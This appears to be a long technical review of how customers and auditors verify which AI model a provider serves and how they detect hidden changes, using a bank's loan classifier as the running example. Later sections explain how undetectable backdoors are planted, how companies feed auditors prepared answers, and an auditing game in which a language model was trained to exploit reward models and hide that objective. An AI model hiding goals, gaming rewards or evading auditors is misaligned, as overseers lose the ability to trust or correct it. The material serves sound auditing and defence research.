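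Their solution is to write the permitted set-ups into the claim itself. The provider advertises a model together with a list of set-ups in which it may run. For each set-up g, the auditor computes a p-value, p(g), which is the probability of seeing evidence at least this unusual if the service really ran g. The test flags the service only if

the largest p(g) ≤ 0.05

which means that no permitted set-up fits. The evidence includes the agent's working habits, the length of its messages and its answers to separate test prompts, and a single set-up has to explain all of it. If the habits fit only "reasoning on" and the answers fit only "reasoning off", the service fails. This approach follows the idea of tampering as an unapproved change. The lists for open models permit an official 8-bit version, for example, but treat 4-bit versions as substitutes.

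Lu and colleagues tested eight advertised models in 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. Their method kept false alarms within the 5% limit, allowing for sampling error, in all 18. Model equality testing stayed within the limit in one combination and *AgentProv* in none. *AgentProv* raised false alarms in 20% of audits even when the service ran the default set-up. This conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues, but Lu and colleagues rebuilt *AgentProv* from its description, and their version may differ from the original. Their own method detected other models and quantized versions almost perfectly but missed some blends of the advertised model with its predecessor. Several members of the team work at StepFun, an AI company. So far, the developers of each new test have also run the comparison in which the older tests fail, so the bank should give more weight to a method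 that outsiders have tried.

### What audits of resellers found

A reseller or *gateway* gives customers access to many companies' models through one address. Customers can check a gateway more easily than they can check a developer, because they can compare the gateway with the developer's official service. This works even for closed models, whose weights only the developer has.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which resell well-known models unofficially, and compares each service's answers with the known response patterns of many models, a method called *fingerprinting*. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched a Qwen2.5 model. A service sold as Gemini-2.0-flash matched the newer Gemini-2.5-flash, at about seven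 times the price.

According to Wang and colleagues, that study surveyed 17 resellers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them, and 11 endpoints (45.8%) failed the identity check. Three resellers cannot represent the whole market. The fingerprinting method can only match answers to models in its collection, so it may name the wrong substitute even when the advertised model is absent. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it also flagged 14.6% of honest services in their default set-up. False alarms at that rate would account for only three or four of the 11 failures, so the result still suggests a serious problem among unofficial resellers.

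Results were better for OpenRouter, a better-known gateway. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models sold through it with OpenAI's own service, and all nine passed. But their test can miss partial substitution, called *dilution* in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). That paper also cites evidence that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

Gateways can alter a service without changing the model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes gateways that limit requests or answers to shorter lengths than the model supports. If a gateway cut off the last pages of an applicant's accounts, the advertised model would write a memo from incomplete figures.

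A customer can test a reseller for a few cents. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use five prompts that require the model to choose from a fixed set, such as numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The auditor collects 5,000 answers from the official service once, then sends each reseller 250 requests and compares the frequencies. For four models with published costs, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct when a reseller served either the real model or a complete substitute.

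The frequencies can also indicate how much traffic a reseller diverts. If it sends a share π of requests to a substitute, then for each option

observed frequency = (1 − π) × official frequency + π × substitute's frequency

Suppose the official service picks the number 7 in 60% of its answers, the substitute in 20% and the reseller in 52%. Then π is 0.2, meaning the reseller sends a fifth of the requests to the substitute. The estimate fails if the reseller recognises the test prompts, which it could do because five fixed questions about numbers and colours look different from a customer's usual loan applications. A changed system prompt or sampling setting can also trigger an alarm for some models, so a customer should ask about the reseller's settings before alleging fraud.

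### Closed models and changes over time

If the bank buys a closed model directly from its developer, it has no independent reference and can only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones. This detects changes but cannot establish that the first version was the advertised one.

The cheapest method works only if the service returns the probability of each token along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and detected 37 changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But many services do not return probabilities, so their customers have to work from the text alone.

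Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found an inexpensive way to detect changes to a model behind an API. They look for *border inputs*, short prompts for which two candidates for the first output token tie for the highest score. The service then picks each about half the time, even at a temperature close to zero. Because the software divides the difference between the scores by the temperature, a small difference has a much larger effect at low temperatures. If a change to the model raises one of the two scores by 0.01, the probability of that token rises from 50% to only 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. A tiny change to the model thus turns a mixture of two answers into a single repeated one. Classifier markers near a decision boundary work in a similar way.

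To find border inputs, the customer sends random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose answers differ. The customer then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. Three answers to one tied prompt would agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the method averages over five prompts.

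The method ranked a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one 90% of the time in tests on nine open models that the researchers had deliberately altered. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model equality testing, also run at temperature zero, needed $67 a year to reach 88%. In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year at these endpoints' prices.

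These results may not carry over to the most capable closed models. In a wider survey of 131 endpoints, all with an average price of at most 50 cents per million tokens, the researchers found border inputs on at most 78%. The method also requires access to the first token the model produces. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, and major developers such as OpenAI and Google also hide the full reasoning of some of their models.

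A customer cannot distinguish an approved update from a fault such as Anthropic's three bugs by looking at the answers alone. A cooperative provider could supply better evidence, such as the secret watermark in reasoning summaries that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. Without such help, the most useful thing the bank can do is record its border inputs on the days it runs the January test. If there is a later alarm, the bank will then know that the test results may no longer describe the service, even if the provider never explains what changed.

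## Can a provider prove which model gave an answer or passed an audit?

If the provider cooperates, the bank no longer has to guess from the answers which model produced them. The simplest way to cooperate is to disclose enough about the random choices behind a memo that someone else can repeat the calculation.

### Repeating the calculation

Running the same model on the same prompt rarely reproduces a long text exactly, even at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the graphics card, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Most of these differences are harmless, but if one changes a word, everything after it can change too. Karvonen and colleagues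 cite an experiment in which one model, at temperature zero and with the same input and software, gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs. Special software can remove this variation, but only if the provider and the checker use the same hardware and the same version of everything else.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, tolerates the variation. The checker feeds the provider's finished text through a reference copy of the model in one pass, rather than generating a second text. At each position, it computes which word the model should have picked given the provider's preceding words, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Such a pass is also often three to five times faster than generating the text.

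The provider and the checker also share a random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. Common serving software picks each word by adding noise to every score and taking the highest sum. If the noise has a suitable distribution (the Gumbel distribution), each word comes up with the same probability as under the temperature formula given earlier. The seed fixes the noise, so the checker can recompute it and measure

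gap = highest value of (score + t × noise) − (score + t × noise) for the provider's word

Suppose "The risk is" can continue with three words, at t = 1:

| Word | Score | Noise from the seed | Sum | Gap if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| high | 1.00 | 1.28 | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| low | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 2.20 |

The checker expects "moderate". If the memo has "high" instead, rounding could explain the gap of 0.02, but it could not explain "low". Without the seed, "low" would not look suspicious, since the model produces it 14% of the time.

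The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs. In tests on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could tell 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). A subtler change, storing only the intermediate results at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model still picks the expected token more than 95% of the time. On one model, the standard version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the checker accepted two types of graphics card as honest.

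Fixing the seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures how unlikely the text's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. A provider can defeat that test by serving a 4-bit model and adjusting the temperature until the average matches the expected value. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model after this adjustment.

The provider has to let customers set the seed and has to disclose how its software uses it. At temperature zero there is no noise, so a customer can check an open model without the provider's help, but a dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and another model at other temperatures. Replay also requires the weights. For a closed model, the bank would have to rely on the provider's own checks or on an auditor the provider had trusted with the weights.

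### Fingerprints of internal values

A provider can also record some of the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, keeps the 128 largest values from the last hidden layer and encodes them compactly. Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues propose alongside their token test, multiplies all the values by a random matrix to shrink them to a short list. In both cases the checker runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. Activations differ slightly even when the chosen words agree, so each token carries more evidence. Activation-DiFR needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, and sent 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods for the same accuracy.

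Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization. Their experiments suggest that the problem is the threshold rather than the fingerprint, because they could detect 4-bit weights from TOPLOC's data within a few tokens after calibrating for each model.

Both fingerprints show that the model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could write "low risk" into the bank's memo, run the edited memo through the genuine model and send a valid fingerprint. This would save the provider no money, since it would still have to run the full model. Fingerprints therefore protect reasonably well against a provider that wants to cut costs, but poorly against deliberate changes to what the memo says.

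Checking these fingerprints requires a copy of the weights and a graphics card. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, try to remove both requirements for the customer. The provider commits to its activations by publishing a short value that fixes them without revealing them, and later opens the parts the customer asks for. For a LLaMA2 model, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the customer's check took 0.12% of that time. But the check covers only selected layers, so the chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which layers the customer picks. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment checks do not establish provenance. The checks show that a number belongs to the record the provider committed to, but the provider may have made up that record. The scheme also depends on a trusted party to generate its public parameters and keep the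 underlying secret hidden.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. The provider commits to all the activations, then reveals only those along a path through the network and the weights involved. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the customer's check took 12 milliseconds, with about 3.4 megabytes of data. A full cryptographic proof for the same model took 388 seconds to produce.

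### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof covers the whole calculation and reveals nothing about the weights. For a language model it has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. It cannot later use other weights under the same commitment.
2. **Compute.** The provider runs the model in a version that uses only whole numbers, because the proof needs exact results, and keeps every intermediate value.
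3. **Prove.** The provider shows that each value follows from earlier ones. Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations. For other functions, the provider shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.
4. **Verify.** The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, without seeing the weights.

Verifying can take far less work than computing because one random check can cover thousands of results. Suppose a tiny model has the weights 2 and 3. The provider claims that the input (1, 4) gives 14 and the input (5, 2) gives 16. The customer picks two random multipliers, say 3 and 7, and combines the inputs into 3 × (1, 4) + 7 × (5, 2) = (38, 26). Applying the weights gives 2 × 38 + 3 × 26 = 154, which matches the same combination of the claimed results, 3 × 14 + 7 × 16. If the provider had claimed 15 instead of 14, the claimed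 results would combine to 157 and the check would fail.

A provider that knew the multipliers in advance could cheat by claiming 21 and 13, because the two errors cancel, so the multipliers must be chosen after the provider commits. In practice, the software derives them from a hash of everything the provider has already committed to, so nobody has to exchange messages. The customer in this toy version uses the weights directly, while real proof systems run similar checks on committed values.

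### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM took about 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, although one pass can cover a finished text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) ran the public version of zkLLM on 2,048 tokens at once and measured 47.8 seconds per layer, or about 25 minutes for 32 layers, which is roughly 0.75 seconds per token. The published systems it compares take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token.

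Two systems from November 2026 are much faster than zkLLM. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which is meant to expose both a cheaper model swapped in by a reseller and an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai and compares it with FlashProve:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
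|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights, 16 billion used per token) |
| Speed on one graphics card | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (44 per second) | 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens |
| Time relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times across the models tested | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of proof | 135 mebibytes | About 19 megabytes |
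| What one proof checks | Every token, the random sampling and the point at which the answer stops | By default, one token |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The overhead figure for FlashProve comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The speeds can't be compared directly because the hardware and models differ.

FlashProve's default proof would give the bank little evidence about a whole memo. An optional mode checks every token, but it applies a looser test than whether the model ranked that token first. It also accepts an answer that someone has cut short, and it does not check random sampling. Sable covers all of this, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices. But its proofs leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. For now, Sable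 suits open models, whose commitment anyone can recompute from the public files.

Both systems' proofs cover the whole-number version of a model, which differs slightly from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token first as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differs from its 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. A bank that wanted proofs would have to run its January test on the whole-number version and have the provider serve that same version.

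As with the classifier, the bank can pick memos at random after delivery and ask for proofs of only those. If the provider secretly sends 2% of requests to another model, a random sample of 150 memos has a 95% chance of including at least one that the provider cannot prove. At Sable's price, 150 proofs would cost $9.60. The IMMACULATE scheme also combines random sampling with proofs, and it ties the unsampled requests to a chain of hashes.

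### When the evaluated model is not the released one

A proof links an answer to a model commitment. Customers also need to know whether the committed model is the one that passed the tests, which they cannot tell from its name.

Llama 4 Maverick, the model in FlashProve's tests, is the best-known example. When Meta released it in April 2025, it advertised a score that put the model second on LMArena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The voters had judged an experimental chat version that Meta did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but many readers took the ranking to describe the model they could download. LMArena then said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised that version to appeal to voters. The released model came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

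If LMArena had received the weights and published their hash beside the score, anyone could have compared that hash with the hash of the downloadable weights. The provider of a closed model needs another way to show that the model tested is the one it serves.

### Audits in protected hardware

One way to prove which model passed an audit is to run the audit inside a trusted execution environment, whose processor signs a statement of what it has loaded. The developer supplies the encrypted weights and the auditor supplies encrypted test questions. A program that both have read loads the weights and questions, runs the test and outputs the score, along with hashes of the model, the questions and the program. The auditor does not see the weights, and the developer cannot train the model on the questions because it does not see them. If customer-facing servers later attest to the same model hash,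 the score applies to the model they run.

Judging by the slowdowns measured for protected graphics cards, such an audit should take little longer than an ordinary test. It relies on the same assumptions as any other attestation. The program has to fix the sampling temperature and the system prompt as well as the weights.

Some providers already have the serving half of this arrangement. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes services that keep prompts private by running models in protected hardware. Public logs preserve the signed attestations, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Protected hardware is still little used. On OpenRouter, the gateway mentioned earlier, providers that have it carry at most 0.5% of roughly 25 trillion tokens a day.

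Protected hardware does not make a provider trustworthy in every respect. A security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to many providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers. According to Miller, one of them was apparently Phala, which serves models only from protected hardware.

### Zero-knowledge audits

A developer can also prove an audit result cryptographically. For the loan classifier, the bank would first commit to the weights. The auditor would then choose 1,000 applications, and the bank would prove a statement such as "the committed classifier approves 61% of these applicants from one district and 58% of those from the other". The auditor learns the two rates and nothing about the weights. Later, the bank could give any applicant a proof that the same classifier decided their application.

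The order of these steps matters because, if the auditor revealed the applications first, the bank could commit to a model made to do well on them. The source of the data matters too, because a proof can be valid even if the test cases make the model look better than it is.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) review several such systems in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*. ZKAudit proves how a developer trained a model and what the training data contained, without revealing the data or the weights. It supports checks for censorship and copyrighted material, and has been applied to a small image classifier and a recommendation model. Another system publishes fairness figures computed from encrypted contributions by more than 1,000 participants.

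Scaramuzza and colleagues' framework, ZKMLOps, organises the work surrounding the proof: deciding what to commit to, which proof system to use and which files the auditor needs. They apply it to an audit of financial risk models and measure its performance on models of tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, an image classifier. The framework itself adds a stable amount of time, which becomes negligible as the proofs grow. They conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits, where an auditor asks for evidence occasionally and can wait for it. They treat the proofs as evidence to inform, not replace, an auditor's judgement about compliance.

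### Prepared answers

Without a commitment or attestation, an audited company can give the auditor different answers from those it gives everyone else. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. An auditor with only black-box access needs some other reason to doubt the answers.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, use what the auditor already knows about the correct answers to detect manipulation. Suppose the auditor sends a bank 1,000 old loan applications, 500 from each of two districts. The bank's real classifier would approve 300 from the first district and 200 from the second, so the bank changes 100 refusals in the second to approvals to look fair. If most of those 100 applicants defaulted, the changes introduce up to 100 extra errors, which an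 auditor with its own repayment records can find. An auditor who expects an error rate of about 10% would then measure nearly 20%, which suggests that someone altered the answers.

The records an auditor uses must be private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a company can easily fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset, because the company has the same data and can work out which answers the auditor will find plausible. They also establish when the auditor's private knowledge is enough to prevent manipulation, and use two standard datasets to show how much unfairness a company can hide before the auditor notices.

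Some manipulation always remains hidden. If all 100 applicants in the example had repaid their loans, changing their refusals to approvals would make the answers more accurate, and the auditor would see nothing suspicious. Yet these refusals did the most harm, because the bank turned away people who would have repaid.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) deals with a company that answers honestly and changes its model after the audit. It calls an audit ε-manipulation-proof if the auditor's questions S and fairness estimate m satisfy

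largest |fairness(h) − m| ≤ ε

over every possible model h that gives the audited answers to S. The company may replace its model, but as long as the new one keeps those answers, the estimate stays within ε of the truth.

This works for simple models. Suppose the auditor knows that the classifier approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off, and finds that it declines an income of $39,000 and approves one of $41,000. If 1% of each district's applicants fall between those figures, any income cut-off model that gives the same two answers has a gap in approval rates within one percentage point of the auditor's estimate. But a large neural network is so flexible that a few thousand answers barely constrain its other answers. The auditor must also be able to repeat the questions later without the company recognising them.

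### Who can use these protections

The strongest methods all depend on the provider, which is the party under suspicion. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences for language model services, 20 of which protect against the provider. Ten of those 20 are the cryptographic and hardware protections that customers cannot adopt on their own. Customers could deploy only six of the 20 alone. Five of those six disguise sensitive words in a prompt, which protects the customer's data but cannot identify the model. The sixth is model equality testing, the statistical comparison of answers described earlier.

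The survey's literature search ended in June 2026, before FlashProve and Sable appeared. Those systems don't change the result, because only the provider can run the prover. Replay with a shared seed has the same limitation at any temperature above zero.

A provider might cooperate to win customers or because a contract requires it. But Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request. So before signing a contract, the bank would have to negotiate for that right, and a small customer of a large provider may have little chance of getting it.

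## What can an auditor find at each level of access?

Suppose a contractor trained the bank's loan classifier, and the bank later hires an auditor to find out whether the contractor hid anything in it. The auditor has no trusted original to compare it with, because even the version the bank approved in January came from the contractor. What the auditor can find depends on what the bank and the contractor hand over or, for the rented language model, on what the provider hands over.

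### Five kinds of access

| What the auditor can use | A question this makes answerable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or text from the model (black-box) | Does the classifier approve fewer applicants from one district than from another with the same figures? | Someone could train an imitation on the answers |
| Token probabilities (one form of "grey-box" access) | How close did the model come to writing "low risk" instead of "high risk"? | An imitation takes fewer queries |
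| Fine-tuning | Does the model have an ability that it doesn't show in ordinary use? | Further training can remove safeguards |
| Weights and internal computations (white-box) | Which figures and internal values push an application towards "decline"? | Anyone who copies the weights can run the model |
| Training data, code, documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Did the developer know about a flaw in the data? | Personal records or trade secrets could leak |

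An auditor who can see token probabilities needs fewer samples. If a language model begins one memo in 1,000 with the word "Approved", an auditor who sees only text needs about 3,000 memos for a 95% chance of seeing one. An auditor who sees the probabilities can read that 0.1% probability from a single request.

Access to the weights speeds up the search for failures. Suppose a classifier takes 200 input figures and returns a score. Without the weights, an auditor who wants to learn how each figure affects one applicant's score has to change the figures slightly, one at a time, which takes 201 queries. With the weights, one calculation gives all 200 effects (the *gradient*) and indicates which changes are most likely to cause a wrong answer. The bank's classifier returns only a label, so an auditor without the weights would learn nothing from most of these small changes.

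An auditor who can fine-tune a model can test it for hidden abilities. If the model improves sharply at a task after being fine-tuned on one or two worked examples, it probably had most of the ability already.

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels. According to Casper and colleagues, only this access lets an auditor evaluate a developer's data and methods, but it does not by itself let the auditor query the model. An auditor who had every document but no access to the model could explain how the contractor built the classifier but could not test it.

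### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and tends to miss failures that ordinary test sets also miss, such as backdoors. The auditor also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If the provider filters out improper requests before they reach the language model, a good result may reflect the filter, and the same model could behave badly when run without it.

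Genuine answers can also mislead an auditor, because a classifier can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on something improper. Casper and colleagues also consider explanations based only on queries unreliable, which matters to applicants who are entitled to a reason for a refusal. They compare auditing with queries alone to judging software without reading or modifying its code. When they wrote in early 2024, publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on queries.

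Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Their main reason is that the answer to a query is definitely the system's own behaviour, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. For example, if the contractor's training data contains few applicants from one district, the classifier may or may not treat applicants from that district worse. Queries also keep trade secrets and private data undisclosed, and they are easy to repeat often. An auditor can use them to test situations that have not yet arisen, and can run the same test again after the bank retrains the classifier.

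For Cen and Alur, the purpose of the audit determines what access the auditor needs. They treat an audit as a statistical test, so the auditor can calculate the evidence required after choosing the claim to test and the tolerable error rates. Suppose the claim is that the classifier approves applicants from two districts at the same rate. If the true rates are 60% and 55%, the auditor needs about 2,050 applications from each district to detect the gap with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Labels are enough for this test, and reading the weights would add little. To test a claim that the contractor did not know about the gap, the auditor needs access to documents and staff, because no number of labels can show what the contractor knew.

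The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries are sometimes insufficient, because they cannot reveal a developer's intentions, show whether the developer followed good practice, or supply every fact that a legal claim may need. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the scrutiny desired, and do not demand full access for every audit. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had.

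Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much access an auditor should have by default. Cen and Alur expect a reason for each step beyond queries, and they think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because an audit tailored to one system cannot be repeated across many. Casper and colleagues regard a result based only on queries as weak evidence about any input the auditor did not try. Cen and Alur have the better argument when the audit concerns a gap in approval rates, since the harm is in the labels the model outputs. A hidden change is harder for both sides to address when the auditor has no original model for comparison.

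### A backdoor that queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a dishonest contractor who delivers an accurate loan classifier to a bank. The contractor then privately sells applicants instructions for altering the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

In a classifier h with two labels, +1 and −1, the contractor can use a secret key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

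h(x′) = −h(x)

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from one produced by honest training. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying every possible key.

The first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, the same tool the bank uses to approve its model files. The contractor adds a second calculation beside the classifier. This calculation treats most of the application as a message and the least important digits as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the second calculation overrides the classifier. Only someone with the private key can work out digits that form a valid signature.

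Suppose one in every 2^128 endings is valid. An auditor who sent a billion random applications a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in ten trillion of finding a valid ending. Choosing each query based on earlier answers would not help. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

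White-box access might expose this backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, so an auditor who studies the weights may notice a calculation that a loan classifier does not need. The auditor still could not produce an application that triggers the backdoor. This case supports Casper and colleagues, because the weights could reveal something that no set of queries would.

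### A backdoor that the weights do not reveal

The second construction is undetectable even to an auditor who has the weights. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes

h(x) = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))]

The numbers g and b are random and stay fixed, while training sets only the weights w. An honest contractor would draw the g's from a random number generator, but a dishonest one draws them so that adding a secret key k to any input raises every g·x by about one half, plus some whole number. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term in the sum changes sign. For example, if the terms are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2, adding the key changes their total from 0.7 to −0.7, and the label flips.

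To anyone without the key, the rigged numbers look random. An efficient method of telling them from truly random ones would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to base encryption on, including encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

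The contractor can give the auditor the weights, the training data and even the random numbers without exposing the backdoor. Outside-the-box access would not help much, because the contractor ran the agreed training method on the agreed data. A proof that training followed the agreed steps would not reveal the backdoor unless it covered where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, or that several parties generate them together. This works only when the contractor provides computing power for a method the customer has specified. They leave open the harder case, in which a contractor hired for its expertise also chooses the method.

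### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem proves that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that real attackers use them or that ordinary backdoors are equally hard to detect. If an attacker alters a model after approval, an auditor can still detect the change by comparing the file's hash with that of the approved version.

The result about reading weights covers networks with one hidden layer. Most modern networks have many layers, all of them trained, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not know whether the second backdoor would survive such training. The signature-based backdoor can survive, because they show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but standard further training leaves its weights unchanged. An auditor who obtains one application before and after the contractor's alteration can get the second backdoor's key by subtracting one version from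 the other.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend undetectable backdoors to deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed and whose later layers meet a smoothness condition. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, rather than letting an attacker flip a label at will.

Backdoors planted through training data are more vulnerable to reconstruction. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of the examples they add. If 1,000 labelled examples can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language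 models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no set-up produced a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

This result would help the bank after an incident, when it has examples of applications that triggered the backdoor. It is less useful to an auditor who has no examples and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover direct edits to the weights or rigged random numbers, which are the methods used to plant the undetectable backdoors.

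### Scanning for a trigger

Backdoor scanners try to find a trigger without having an example of it by working backwards from the model's output, a method called *trigger inversion*. Neural Cleanse, an early scanner for image classifiers, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign a given label to images of every other class. It repeats the search for each label and flags a label as a possible backdoor target if its pattern is much smaller than the rest. The search normally uses gradients, which require white-box access.

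This approach has two weaknesses for the loan classifier. With only three labels, the scanner has little basis for flagging one as unusual. It could also raise a false alarm, because a pattern can change the predicted label even in a model with no backdoor. The patch that Roy and colleagues designed for their memory attack often misled an unaltered classifier too.

Triggers can also be more complicated than a patch or a word, such as a sentence structure or a writing style. Blocking a single example of such a trigger achieves little, because the attacker can write another. Kaneko used an existing inversion method to label examples, then tried to reconstruct the trigger's whole rule from them. This worked for rules of up to moderate complexity, but more complex rules required more and more examples.

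### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the correct score for an applicant is 2x + 1, where x is one figure from the accounts. The contractor's model gives roughly correct scores almost everywhere, but its backdoor returns 99 at x = 5 instead of 11. To score an applicant with x = 5, the defender queries the model at two random points rather than at x = 5 itself. If the points are x = 1 and x = 3, the model returns 3 and 7, and the straight line through these values gives 11 at x = 5. One of the random points might be corrupted, so the defender repeats the procedure with other pairs and takes the median result.

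This defence needs only black-box access, and with more input figures the defender still uses pairs of points on a line through the applicant's data. But the correct answers must be close to a simple function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. Errors also grow with the number of input figures. With 50, their basic method for linear functions guarantees a score within 10 points only if the model's scores are within 0.01 points of a linear rule on most inputs. A bank whose lending followed such a simple rule could probably train its own classifier. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present their work as preliminary evidence that such defences may be possible for large neural networks.

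The 2022 paper proposes a different defence, which runs the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. It works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

### Auditing games

The theorems concern the best possible attacker, while auditing games measure how well people find particular hidden behaviours. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team investigates the model without being told what the behaviour is.

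Anthropic ran such a game with four teams in 2025. It had trained a language model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this. For instance, the model would recommend films when nobody had asked, because it had learned that reward models overrate such answers. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. But the fourth team lacked both the data and the weights, so it is unclear from this game how much each contributed.

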